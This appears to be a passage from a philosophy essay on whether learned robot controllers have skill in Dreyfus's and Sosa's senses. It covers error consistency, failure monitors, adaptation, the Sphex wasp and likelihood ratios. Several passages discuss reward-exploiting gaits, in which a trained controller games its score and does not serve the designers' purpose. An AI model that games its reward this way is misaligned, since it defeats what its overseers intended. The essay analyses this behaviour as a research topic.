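Whether a change is relevant may also depend on the performer's sensors. A useful test is whether the same sensor readings still require the same movement. After someone moves a robot's only camera, the same image requires a different reach, so the change is relevant to the controller, though not to somebody watching from across the room. A new tablecloth does not change the correct reach, and OpenVLA-OFT coped well with new backgrounds. In compounding error, the change is the performer's own slip, which is relevant to both robots and people.

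A controller can also ignore a change that does matter. For example, the arm still fetched the alphabet soup after its instruction changed to tomato sauce. People make similar slips, as when someone who means to visit a friend on a Saturday drives toward the office instead. But the driver's destination normally determines her route, and habit takes over when she is distracted. The arm seems to have responded to the scene almost regardless of its instruction. This looks like a difference in the structure of the ability, like the difference between the two pupils.

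Still, this difference may be specific to particular controllers rather than inherent to learning. Firestone describes a similar problem in networks that classify pictures. Many networks classified a cat as an elephant when its fur was replaced with elephant skin. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the category, and those networks began to classify by shape. Demonstrations that paired the same scene with different instructions would likewise make the scene an unreliable guide and favor controllers that use the words.

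A robot with a reward-exploiting gait responds to something that matters for its score but not for the designers' purpose. Buckner replies that people notoriously do the same. Players of the video game Fallout 4 discovered they could gain experience points by building and dismantling copper statues, and some did this for twelve hours straight. Nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game, and the usual remedy is to change it so that the trick no longer earns points. Like the Fosbury flop, this example suggests that exploiting a score is not enough to distinguish robots from skilled people.

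### Whether people and robots fail in the same cases

Two performers may succeed equally often but find different cases difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with a number they call error consistency. Both performers attempt the same n trials, and each trial counts as an agreement if both succeed or both fail. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂ and their failures are unrelated, the expected rate of agreement is

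c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If A is the rate at which they actually agree, their error consistency is

κ = (A − c) / (1 − c)

A κ of 1 means that the person and the robot always succeed and fail on the same trials, 0 means that they agree only as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts. Suppose each fails 20 of 100 trials. By chance they would share about 4 failures and agree in 68 trials. If they share 12 failures, they agree in 84 trials, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

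Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and networks that had classified the same pictures, including 1,280 in which an object had the shape of one thing and the texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On these 1,280 pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a second network, which was designed to resemble the primate visual system. The two networks tended to fail on the same pictures, but their failures were only weakly related to people's. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies.

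*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a similar gap for four more recent vision models. Even on pictures that every participant placed in the same category, the models agreed with people 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. So disagreement among people about difficult pictures can't explain the gap.

However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out that part of the low error consistency comes from differences in accuracy. If a person succeeds in 95 percent of trials and a robot in 50 percent, then c is 0.5. Even if the robot fails every trial that the person fails, they agree in only 55 percent of trials, and κ is 0.1. Comparing an expert with a mediocre robot without accounting for this difference would therefore make their failures look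 almost unrelated, no matter how similar their strategies were.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the measure is also noisy. When they simulated two performers whose true κ was 0.5, the range of plausible estimates was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. When they reanalyzed earlier results, the general gap between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between networks did not.

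These experiments test picture sorting, which is not skillful coping. A robot arm that misjudges a cup can look again as it gets closer, whereas a network that sorts a picture in one look cannot. Different mistakes would also not show by themselves that the robot lacks skill, as the example of the two pedestrians suggests. They would probably mean that people and robots rely on different information, and the critic would still need to explain why the robot's information is the wrong kind for the task.

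### Whether the performer notices

A person who throws clay while wearing prisms sees it land to one side. People continually make checks like this during ordinary movements, according to Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. Someone opening a drawer feels her hand close on the handle before she pulls, and if an object begins to slip from her fingers, a reflex tightens her grip within about 75 milliseconds.

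A controller that uses action chunking may act for half a second to two seconds on a single observation. If somebody knocks the arm during that time, the motors only push it back toward the commanded position, whether or not that position is still right. When the chunk ends, the controller produces new movements, but it usually has no separate signal that something is going wrong.

Engineers can add a monitor that checks whether a controller's successive predictions are consistent, as Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. Suppose a controller predicts 16 movements, carries out 8 and then predicts 16 more. The last 8 movements in the old prediction and the first 8 in the new one cover the same moments. The monitor measures the gap between these two sets of movements and warns that the robot is behaving erratically if the gap exceeds a set threshold.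 It doesn't need recordings of earlier failures.

This monitor uses information that the controller already produces but cannot itself use to detect failures. It would still miss some of them. The arm that fetched the wrong can moved smoothly toward it, so its successive predictions may well have agreed. Agia therefore adds a second check, in which a model that handles both images and language judges whether the robot is making progress on its task.

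People also miss some of their own failures. Walkers circle in a forest without realizing it, and chess players overlook better moves. But they lack information that would reveal the mistake. A robot arm whose camera plainly shows tomato sauce still standing on the table has that information but doesn't use it.

Hubert Dreyfus's experts need not be able to report their errors, so a critic should not require this of a controller. A person holding a hammer only has to feel that her grip is slightly off and shift it. In this practical sense, a kart controller that reliably steers back from the edge also registers that it is off course. A controller trained only on clean demonstrations may not do this, so whether compounding error differs in kind from an expert's errors depends on how the controller was trained.

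The difference is clearer with reward-exploiting gaits. The player who spends all day building statues usually knows that she is exploiting the game and could describe how to play it properly. A controller trained only on the score has no other standard by which circling in a lagoon could count as failing.

### Robots that recover

The best-known robot to recover without outside help is the six-legged one for which Antoine Cully and his colleagues built their catalog of gaits. In 2015 they reported that it could find a new way to walk within about two minutes of losing the use of a leg, without anyone specifying which leg was damaged.

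The robot began with a simulated speed for each gait in the catalog. It tried a promising gait, measured how fast it actually moved, and then revised its predictions for similar gaits. Leaving out measurement noise, the revision after one trial is

new prediction for gait g = s(g) + k · (y − s(h))

Here h is the gait it tried, y is the measured speed, s is the simulated speed, and k is between 0 and 1 and increases with the similarity between g and h. Suppose the simulated speed of the first gait was 0.30 meters per second but the damaged robot reached only 0.10. The prediction is now 0.10 for a similar gait with k = 0.9 and a simulated speed of 0.28, and 0.23 for a very different gait with k = 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.25. The robot therefore tries a different kind of gait. It also gives some preference to gaits whose speeds are more uncertain, and it stops when the measured speed of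 a gait is close to the highest predicted speed.

This is like a person with a sprained ankle who tries walking on her heel, then on the outside of her foot. It is slower and more experimental than the absorbed coping Dreyfus describes, but so is the hour the organist spends getting used to a new organ.

Other robots adapt almost at once. In 2021 Ashish Kumar and his colleagues described rapid motor adaptation, a method for four-legged robots. During training in simulation, the controller receives a summary of hidden conditions such as the friction of the ground and the weight on the robot's back. A second network learns to estimate this summary from the robot's recent movements and sensor readings. On a real robot, the true values are unavailable, so the controller uses the estimate, which changes within a fraction of a second when the robot steps onto a slippery surface. The networks do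 not change. The controller can adapt because it learned during training to walk differently under different conditions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, survey a broader family of such methods, which change a robot's behavior through the information it receives instead of by retraining its network. Some of this information comes from the robot's own attempts. For example, resistance as the robot pushes a part into place may reveal that the fit is tighter than expected. In other cases a person demonstrates the task or corrects the robot, perhaps to show that the parts go together in a different order. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can use such information only in ways its training has prepared it for. They also propose a basic test, in which the information is changed while everything else stays the same, to see whether the behavior changes appropriately.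 The soup-fetching arm would fail this test if its instruction were changed.

Most vision-language-action models do not learn from use. Zhang and Deng describe three training stages, none of which feeds experience from deployment back into the model. People adjust within minutes to a new tool or a heavier door, and over weeks of practice they improve at the steps they still get wrong. Zhang and Deng report that robots can now store some kinds of experience, but not yet without human involvement.

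### Whose recovery is it?

A critic may object that these recoveries are the engineers' work. Cully's team built the catalog and chose speed as the standard of success, and Agia describes his methods as working "around" the controller. The objection has some force when a person has to step in each time, as in the repair for moved cameras by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

The argument has less force when the robot monitors itself and adapts. Engineers designed the mechanism, but people don't design their own brains either, and we don't credit evolution when a person adjusts to prisms. It also doesn't matter much that the monitor is separate from the controller. Martin and colleagues' study of patients with brain damage found that people's recovery, too, depends partly on a mechanism that isn't needed for throwing itself. If a robot has a controller, a monitor and a way of adapting, the fair comparison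 is between the whole robot and a whole person.

Adding parts creates a problem for the defender, because the argument is then about the whole robot rather than the controller. A robot's recovery with the help of a monitor does not show that the controller could cope alone. Given that recovery, however, a critic cannot generalize from the failures of a bare controller to every robot that contains one.

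People also have many ways of recovering that work together, while each of these robots has one or two that somebody prepared for particular kinds of trouble. Cully's robot could search only among the gaits in its catalog, and a controller that adapts to friction may do nothing useful when a person asks for a different can. Human adaptation has limits too, since adjusting a throw to prisms may not carry over to pointing.

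It is hard to judge whether people adapt from less experience than robots without an agreed way of counting experience. A single robot demonstration may contain hundreds of images, and a person throwing with prisms for the first time already has a lifetime of practice. Buckner estimates that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy might amount to tens of thousands of training examples, counting changes in viewpoint and replay during sleep.

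### Degree and kind

The table applies the five criteria to the four kinds of failure. "Degree" means people show a similar pattern, though often a milder one. "Kind" means the human cases include no clear equivalent. "Untested" means no experiment described so far compares robots with people on that point.

| Failure | Steepness | Relevance of the change | Same cases | Noticing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
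| Distribution shift | Degree | Kind if the controller ignores its instruction, otherwise degree | Untested | Kind without a monitor | Kind if nothing can adapt |
| Compounding error | Degree | Degree | Untested | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Adversarial perturbation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reward-exploiting gait | Does not apply | Degree | Untested | Kind | Degree |

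The row for adversarial perturbations is empty because nobody can search people for weaknesses as thoroughly as engineers can search a controller. For reward-exploiting gaits, the difference in recovery counts as one of degree, because human players and controllers both tend to keep using a trick that scores well until somebody changes the rules.

Whether a learned controller's failures differ in kind from an expert's depends on how engineers built and trained the robot. They do differ when the controller does not respond to its instruction, cannot detect trouble and cannot adapt, because an expert who makes a mistake still has most of her ways of correcting it, and such a controller never had them. A walking robot that adjusts to a slippery floor, or finds a new gait after being damaged, does not fit that description. The third premise therefore holds for some learned controllers but not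 others, and has to be checked for each robot.

### A matched experiment

To find out whether people and robots fail in the same cases, researchers could have skilled operators control the robot's arm remotely, seeing only what its cameras show, with the same delay and without feeling what the hand touches. The operators would practice until they succeeded about as often as the learned controller on the unaltered task. The operators and the controller would then be tested on the same several hundred altered scenes, with moved objects, dimmed lamps, shifted cameras and swapped instructions.

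The alterations would have to make the operators fail about half the time, because Klein and colleagues show that error consistency is easiest to interpret when the human results are evenly split. Choosing only alterations that are hard for people could bias the comparison, as Ullman's patches did, so a second set should be hard for the controller. The researchers would compute κ between pairs of operators, between separately trained controllers, and between operators and controllers. Each operator should see the scenes in a different random order, since people learn and get tired as they work.

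A second part of the experiment would measure recovery. One alteration, such as a camera turned by 10 degrees, would stay in place for 50 trials in a row, and nobody would retrain the controller or advise the operator. A robot could still use any monitor or means of adapting it already had. Operators would press a button when they thought they were failing, and the researchers would compare the timing of the presses with that of the monitor's warnings.

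If operators working under these limits failed in the same scenes as the robot and recovered no faster, the third premise would lose much of its support, because the robot's failures would seem to come from its poor view of the world. If the operators failed in the same scenes at first but soon improved while the robot did not, the two would differ in recovery rather than in initial ability. The result would most favor the critic if operators rarely failed where the robot did, noticed quickly when they did fail, and improved within a few trials using only the robot's camera images.

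## No skill, or only narrow skill?

Even if the robot in the matched experiment failed in different scenes from the human operators, did not notice its failures and never improved, it might still have a skill that works only under certain conditions. A good violinist is no less skilled because she can't play in thick gloves. A defender of the robot can say that every ability is relative to conditions, and that failure outside those conditions does not count against it.

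### Skill, shape and situation

The philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of competence supports this reply. He treats a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, and divides a complete competence into three parts. Skill is the agent's lasting ability, shape is her temporary condition, and situation is everything outside her that the performance depends on. A review of his book *Epistemic Explanations* gives the example of a driver who knows how to drive (skill), is awake and sober (shape), and has a sound road and good weather (situation).

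In an interview, *The Virtue Epistemologists* (Marshall, 2016), Sosa lists light and distance as parts of an archer's situation. An archer who misses in the dark therefore lacks a complete competence for that shot but has the same skill as at midday. Skill also survives bad shape, and according to *Sosa on scepticism and the background*, a driver keeps her innermost competence even when she is drunk or asleep. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling point out in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* that a drunk archer needed years to acquire his skill but only has to sober up to shoot well again, which is a reason to say that he never lost it. Competence does not have to be perfect either, as their archer hits the bull's-eye with half of his arrows.

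Philosophers draw a similar line between general and specific abilities. Alfred Mele observed that he was able to golf but could not do so just then, because his office was too small. He had the general ability but lacked the specific one, which requires an opportunity here and now. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, thinks that people keep even finely specified abilities when their circumstances change. He compares these abilities to the fragility of a glass wrapped in styrofoam, which the glass keeps even though the wrapping protects it.

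A narrow skill is a general ability in this sense. A robot arm that can put cups on plates only under one particular lamp keeps that ability when the lamp is off.

Sosa's distinction between skill, shape and situation seems easy to apply to robots. Whatever training stored in the network is part of the skill, an overheated motor is part of the shape, and the lamp and the layout of the table are part of the situation. The position of a camera on the wall is arguably part of the situation too. But then nearly every failure in the simulated tests is due to the situation and therefore excused. The example of the drunk archer suggests a stricter rule, under which a failure is excused only if a small repair restores the performance, as one did for a controller whose camera had moved.

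### The stopped clock

A clock stopped at twelve shows the right time at noon. If we may draw the conditions as narrowly as we like, the clock is perfectly competent at telling the time at noon, and its errors at other hours don't count against it. Similarly, any performer that ever succeeds has a success rate of 100% if we count only the cases in which it succeeds.

Sosa offers a partial answer, since he thinks a competence can fall short in breadth as well as in reliability. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would rarely miss, but Sosa calls this an unimpressive competence. Buhr and colleagues add that, on his account, interesting competences must cover a broader field. But an unimpressive competence is still a competence, and the clock does not seem to have even a slight skill at telling the time, so the defender still needs a limit that excludes the clock but not the robot.

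Counting successes is not enough to distinguish narrow skill from no skill. Lewis Carroll compared a stopped clock, which is right twice a day, with a clock that loses a minute a day and is right only once in 720 days. The slow clock is more useful because its hands move with the time, so anyone who knows how far behind it is can correct for the error. Similarly, if a robot arm misses every cup by the same few centimeters, its reach still varies with the cup's position, unlike that of an arm that always reaches for the same spot, though the second arm may pick up more cups if people usually leave them there.

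### Limits on the conditions

One possible rule is that anyone who claims a skill must state its conditions before the test. This would prevent a developer from explaining away each failure afterwards by finding something unusual about the light. But it would not separate skill from its imitations, because the owner of a clock stopped at noon can also announce in advance that it tells the time at noon, test it then on a hundred days and report a perfect score.

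We could also count only conditions that the performer normally meets. As Gómez Alonso notes, nobody has to drive in a hurricane to count as a good driver. The standard works for drivers because so many share the same roads. For a robot, it is less clear whose normal conditions should count. If we use the robot's own, the clock would again count as skilled, because it might hang in a canteen that people enter only at noon. If we use the conditions people normally meet, the standard may be unfair to a machine with different senses.

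On Sosa's account, the norms of a domain select the relevant conditions. Gómez Alonso thinks these selections reflect a community's practical interests, while the underlying disposition is a real property of the agent. Two people may be equally likely to lose their temper in a traffic jam, but only the one who also gets angry in a wide range of other situations is irascible. Similarly, two observers might agree about exactly which conditions a robot can handle and still disagree about whether to call it skilled.

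A motto that Gómez Alonso takes from Aesop makes it harder to excuse a failure by citing special conditions. In the fable, an athlete boasts of an enormous jump he once made in Rhodes, and a listener tells him to pretend that this is Rhodes and jump. If he has the ability, he should be able to use it here too. He could reasonably refuse if the ground were deep mud, since that affects jumping, but not because the spectators are different. Likewise, a robot's defender should have to explain why a changed condition interferes with the movement, not merely point out that it has changed.

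The most useful limit is that the performer must control real variation within the stated conditions. The philosopher Ellen Fridland argues that control is central to skill and that theories which reduce skill to knowledge of facts fail to explain control. She distinguishes motor control, which adjusts the fine details of a movement, from selective attention to relevant features and strategic control, which fits the movement to the performer's goals.

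For motor control, we can compare a performer with the best fixed routine, meaning a recorded movement that it could replay without using its sensors:

K(C) = S(C) − S₀(C)

Here S₀(C) is the highest success rate that any fixed routine could achieve in conditions C. Suppose a cup may stand anywhere along a 20-centimeter line, and a gripper can pick it up if its aim is within 1 centimeter. The best fixed reach succeeds 10 percent of the time. If a controller succeeds 95 percent of the time, K is 0.85. For a clock checked only at noon, S and S₀ are both 1, so K is 0. Over a full 12 hours, a clock that always shows the right minute has a K of more than 0.99.

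The test is also limited because K measures successful control, not mere responsiveness. The clock that loses a minute a day therefore scores about 0, and an experimenter who gets a low score should check whether the performer's movements at least vary with the situation. A high score does not by itself show skill either, since a thermostat can do better than any fixed heating schedule, and few people would call it skilled.

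Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain would set a higher standard. In their theory of meshed control, an expert's thinking works together with automatic processes. The thinking mainly handles strategy, such as what to attend to or when to change plans, and the automatic processes carry out most of the movement. On this view, a controller that reacts well to every position of the cup has only part of what a human expert has. But it would be odd for a follower of Hubert Dreyfus to raise this objection, since Dreyfus thought that experts at their best do without such thinking.

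### Microworlds

Dreyfus would object instead to the idea that one can have a small share of coping at all. Dreyfus and Dreyfus criticized a similar idea in the artificial intelligence of the late 1960s and early 1970s, when researchers at MIT wrote programs for "microworlds," small domains cut off from everything else. One of these programs, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, obeyed commands in simple English about simulated blocks. The researchers hoped to approach an understanding of the real world by making such domains more realistic and combining them. This didn't happen, and Winograd lost faith in artificial intelligence and began to teach Heidegger in his computer science course.

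Dreyfus and Dreyfus explained the failure with Heidegger's distinction between a universe and a world. A universe is a set of related facts, like the positions of the blocks. A world, like the world of business or the theater, is an organized body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives activities their meaning. A stagehand moves a chair because an actor has to sit there in the second act, and this makes sense only to someone who already knows about sitting and has some idea why people go to plays. Business and the theater each depend on an everyday world and elaborate it, so one could not get everyday life by adding them together. A microworld does not depend on an everyday world in this way, so combining many microworlds produces only a larger universe.

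Someone could make the same argument about a controller that clears tables. A person who clears a table draws on her general familiarity with meals and other people, so she leaves the cup that somebody is still drinking from. She doesn't need to be trained on that case. The controller has learned only how certain images go with certain movements, in cases its designers chose to record. It doesn't have a small part of her ability, just as a person who has memorized the sounds of ten Hungarian sentences doesn't speak a little Hungarian. If this is right, "narrow skill" is the wrong name for what the controller has, and adding more conditions or tasks would not change that.

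This argument is stronger than one based on failures, because it applies even to a controller that never fails within its domain. But it conflates whether narrow abilities can grow into common sense with whether they are already skills. Narrow abilities might never add up to common sense and still be skills. Dreyfus and Dreyfus seem to accept this, since they did not rule out networks that were expert only at chess.

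Dreyfus and Dreyfus's own account of common sense also weakens the argument. They suggest that common sense may be know-how, or knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may simply learn typical responses to their typical behavior. If everyday understanding grows out of many such cases, it is not obvious why a machine that has learned a few hundred of them should have none. Dreyfus and Dreyfus could answer that the child learns these cases as part of a life with purposes, but lacking purposes is a different fault from having learned too few cases.

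The analogy with SHRDLU is also imperfect. Its blocks were simulated, so nothing could happen that its program did not allow for. A robot arm has to deal with real parts that slip and bend, even if it works in only one place.

### Specialists and animals

Human specialists seem to show that a skill can be extremely narrow. A surgeon may perform only hernia repairs, and even experienced basketball players owe a modest part of their shooting skill to the exact spot where they practice. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus could accept these examples. The surgeon's specialty builds on the everyday world she shares with everyone else. If the lights fail or the patient wakes up, she uses what she knows about hospitals and frightened people. Because she has this broad background, her case can't show that a skill is possible without one.

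Animals are a better test, since they do not share our culture. In a passage that White quotes, Hubert Dreyfus says people are special because, unlike animals, they can transform their unthinking engagement with things and discover new structures to think about. This implies that animals also have this unthinking engagement. If an animal can cope with a limited set of situations, coping does not require taking part in human business or theater.

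Critics of animal intelligence often cite a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyzes a cricket as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, she never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in, and on one occasion she repeated the routine forty times. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

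In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced this anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879, and found that it was misleading from the start. Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, and those wasps caught on after two or three repeats, but he treated the first colony's behavior as normal without saying why. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment and got a different result. Wooldridge left their result out, although a book in his references describes it immediately after Fabre's. Later studies by Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann also found varied behavior, as the table shows.

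| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp repeated the inspection 40 times, and others were equally persistent |
| Fabre | *Sphex flavipennis*, second colony | Wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three repeats |
| The Peckhams | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Stopped inspecting after four, four and seven repeats on different days |
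| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp stopped |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repetition may also have a purpose. Some of Teschner's wasps used the trip inside to turn around, so that they could come out head first and seize the caterpillar. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit was almost certainly an adaptation to prey getting stuck in the nest. She listed six natural reasons why a wasp might come out and find her prey missing, so the problem of a displaced cricket can also arise in nature. Caterpillars often slide away on steep sand. One of Teschner's wasps lost hers this way six times. The seventh time, she gripped it in the middle, dragged it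 above the opening and held it back with her legs while she turned around.

But even if the popular story were true and every *Sphex* repeated her routine forever, she would still be adjusting to a good deal of variation within it. Brockmann put the prey in 15 different places, up to 8 centimeters from the nest and in four directions, and even the wasps that never stopped repeating the routine found it and brought it back each time. No fixed series of movements could have done that. These wasps failed to respond to the repetition itself. Similarly, a controller that acts only on its latest camera image can correct the position of its hand and still repeat the same failed grasp indefinitely.

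A wasp with rigid behavior could reasonably count as coping when she provisions her nest, even though a naturalist could make her repeat the same step forty times. She is good at a job that matters to her, even with real disturbances, and the repetitions would show where her skill ends. A critic can reply that the wasp has needs and a controller has none, but that objection is no longer about how narrow the controller's skill is.

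Keijzer suggests that people keep retelling the *Sphex* story partly because it appeals to our automatic habit of sorting things into agents and non-agents. A video of a robot hand closing on empty air may affect us in the same way. The robot stops looking like an agent and starts looking like a mechanism, but this change in our impression is poor evidence about how it succeeded earlier.

### One station and the next

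Suppose a robot arm on an assembly line picks metal brackets out of a tray and presses them into housings. It has never failed at this. If someone shoves its elbow, it steadies itself and carries on, and if it drops a bracket, it retrieves it from the bench. Then the factory moves the arm to the next station, where the brackets are slightly longer and the tray is on the other side. The arm reaches for where the tray used to be, closes its fingers without picking up a bracket, and goes through the pressing motion anyway. On the same day, the manager also moves a worker who has done only the first job for ten years.

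On Sosa's account, we first have to ask who deserves credit for the success at the first station. In Marshall's interview with him, Sosa describes a beginning archer whose hand an expert guides. The beginner may decide when to let go, but he gets no credit for the shot's accuracy if he affects neither the aim nor the tension of the bow. If guide rails steer every bracket into its housing, the arm is in the beginner's position, and most of the credit belongs to whoever designed the station. The shoves and dropped brackets therefore matter, because no rail deals with them.

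The arm also outperforms a fixed routine. If a dropped bracket may land anywhere in a square 40 centimeters wide, and the fingers must come within 1 centimeter of it, the best fixed reach would find it about 0.2 percent of the time. The arm always finds it. The engineers can state these conditions in advance, and the arm meets them every day. The arm therefore has a real but narrow skill by a standard that the stopped clock fails. It also satisfies the weak reading of the argument's first premise, since only the middle reading extends to new settings such as the next station.

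Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain would expect a difference between the arm and the worker even before the move. After a shove, the worker may keep a hand free or change the order of her steps. The arm can recover from any number of shoves without assessing why they keep happening. If strategic control of this kind is necessary for skill, the arm lacks skill at the first station too.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus would also have reason to examine the first station more closely. A real station is never completely isolated from the rest of the world. A colleague may leave a glove in the tray or reach in to take something out, a housing may arrive cracked, or a fire alarm may go off. The worker can deal with these events because she knows what gloves, hands and alarms are, though nobody trained her for them at that bench. The claim that the arm handles the station perfectly means only that it handles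 the variations somebody thought of, such as shoves and dropped parts.

This is the best use of the microworlds argument, because it leads to a prediction that engineers can test without moving the arm from its workstation. If the arm presses a cracked housing together or closes its fingers on a colleague's hand, it lacks something the job requires. If it copes with a long series of such surprises without being prepared for them, either it has acquired some of the shared background or the job never required that background.

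At the next station, the worker would probably be slow and clumsy on her first morning. But she would see at once that the tray had moved, and if she couldn't work out what to do, she would ask someone or watch her neighbor. Sosa counts refraining from an attempt as part of competence in many domains. A hunter has to judge which shots to take, while a competition archer has to shoot when her turn comes. Like most learned controllers, the arm is always in the archer's position, because it produces a movement for every image it receives. An added monitor could stop it at the new station. If it then waited for help, it would be closer to the worker, though it would complete no more brackets.

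The worker's advantages at the next station seem to be separate from her skill at the first. Suppose an injury left her unable to learn a new job but still able to do her old one as well as ever, including recovering from shoves and dropped brackets. We would say that she had kept her skill but lost the capacity to acquire others. It would be strange to say that she had never been skilled, or that the injury had ended her skill, when she could still do the same work just as well.

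A critic could answer that the injured worker, unlike the arm, first learned the job with a full human background. But this is a claim about how each acquired the ability, and the arm's failure at the next station is not evidence for it. The failure does count against the claim that the arm could fit brackets wherever it worked, or that it understood what it was doing in the factory.

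## How strongly does brittleness count as evidence?

The bracket-fitting arm's failure at the next station may make it less probable that the arm copes at the first, but doesn't rule it out. How much less probable depends on how much more likely the arm was to fail if it doesn't cope at the first station than if it does.

### Likelihood ratios

The usual way to express this comparison is a likelihood ratio:

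L = P(failure | coping) / P(failure | no coping)

The numerator is the probability that a robot would fail the test if it coped skillfully, and the denominator is the probability that it would fail if it didn't. The odds of coping are the probability that the robot copes divided by the probability that it doesn't. A failure changes them as follows:

odds after = L · odds before

If L is 1, the failure is not evidence either way.

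Suppose, in an invented example, that copers fail a certain test 30 percent of the time and non-copers fail it 90 percent of the time. L is then 1/3, so someone who began with even odds should lower the probability of coping to 25 percent after seeing the robot fail. But suppose an engineer found the failure by exhaustive search, and such searches find a failure in 90 percent of copers and 95 percent of non-copers. The probability then falls only to about 49 percent, because nearly any robot would have failed. The table adds a third invented case, an easy test that copers almost never fail.

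| Invented test | Copers who fail | Non-copers who fail | Probability of coping after a failure | Probability of coping after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |
| Exhaustive search | 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |
| Easy | 1% | 30% | 3% | 59% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real robots, but some failures are stronger evidence than others. People wearing prism goggles also miss at first when they reach for things, so a robot's first failures after someone moves its only camera are weak evidence against skillful coping. Fetching soup when told to fetch tomato sauce is much stronger evidence, since a person who understood the request would rarely make that mistake.

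The denominator, the failure rate of robots that don't cope, is harder to estimate because there are many ways of not coping. A robot that replays a recorded movement will miss any cup that has moved far enough. A robot that calculates every movement from an accurate model of the room may not cope in Dreyfus's sense either, but it might hardly ever miss. If most robots that don't cope were like the second one and failed only 10 percent of the time, while robots that cope failed 30 percent of the time, a failure would raise the probability that a robot copes from 50 to 75 percent. A critic who treats brittleness as evidence against coping therefore assumes that the likely alternatives to coping are brittle.

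Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they seem when they share a cause. Two independent failures on the ordinary test would lower the probability of coping to 10 percent. But a thousand failures with the same camera turned by the same angle probably have a single cause, so those after the first few add almost no evidence.

### Passing the same test

If a robot passes the ordinary test, the probability that it copes rises from 50 to about 88 percent, because 70 percent of copers pass and only 10 percent of non-copers do. If copers and non-copers were equally likely to pass, they would also be equally likely to fail, and L would be 1. Brittleness therefore can't count as evidence against coping unless robustness would count as evidence for it.

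But passing and failing need not be equally strong evidence. On the easy test, a failure lowers the probability to 3 percent, while a pass raises it only to 59 percent. A critic can therefore consistently treat a robot's failure to put a cup on a plate under a new lamp as strong evidence against skillful coping, and its success as only weak evidence for it.

A critic may also start out much more doubtful, giving coping a probability of 1 percent. A pass on the ordinary test then raises it only to about 7 percent. She can remain confident that the robot doesn't cope, but she should be less confident than before.

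### Brittleness as a symptom

The critic's best reply is that brittleness is a symptom and its cause matters more. A fever is evidence of an infection, but aspirin can lower the fever without curing the infection. Likewise, a robot may fail because it has no concerns of its own, or because it lacks people's shared understanding of what cups and meals are for. Engineers could stop the failures by recording the task under many more lighting conditions, but the robot still wouldn't care about cups.

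This reply is compatible with the symmetry. Passing a test unprepared is different evidence from passing it after training on it. If such training lets robots that cope and robots that don't pass equally often, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about coping. But the critic must then accept that a robot's success in conditions nobody prepared it for is evidence that it copes. If she dismisses that success too, she is no longer treating brittleness as a symptom, because an inability to cope that never affects behavior can't have symptoms.

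In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid (2024) reconsider Dreyfus's criticisms in light of systems that combine learned networks with explicit rules. On the view they discuss, common sense often rests on shared understandings, such as the unwritten rule against checking one's phone during a job interview. They conclude that current systems nearly display the abilities Dreyfus denied to computers, but "in an almost imposter-type way". If no behavior could distinguish an impostor from the real thing, failures couldn't either. But Schuering and Schmid also suggest that people can reinterpret rules when they meet a new kind of challenge, a difference that behavior could reveal. They complain, too, that Dreyfus's claims are "so open-ended", and this is partly why the claims are hard to test.

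### Rival explanations

A missing background is only one possible cause of brittleness. The training data may be too limited, the robot may have a poor sense of touch or none, or it may be unable to learn after training because its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, are frozen. Zhang and Deng think the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because a seven-year-old has learned to open unfamiliar drawers with a single body, while robots trained on more than a million recordings still fail at such tasks. They blame the robots' design, including their sense of touch and their inability to improve with use, but offer their proposals as hypotheses.

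The explanations predict different results when engineers change one of these factors.

| Explanation | More varied data | Better touch | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin data | Large gains in the conditions the data cover | Little gain | Gains, since the robot's own attempts are new data |
| Poor touch | Little gain where contact matters | Large gains where contact matters | Little gain |
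| Frozen weights | Gains that end when conditions change again | Little gain after an unforeseen change | Recovery from changes nobody prepared for |
| No concerns or shared background | Gains only in the kinds of cases someone supplied | Better handling, but no better sense of what the job calls for | Gains only by the designers' standard of success |

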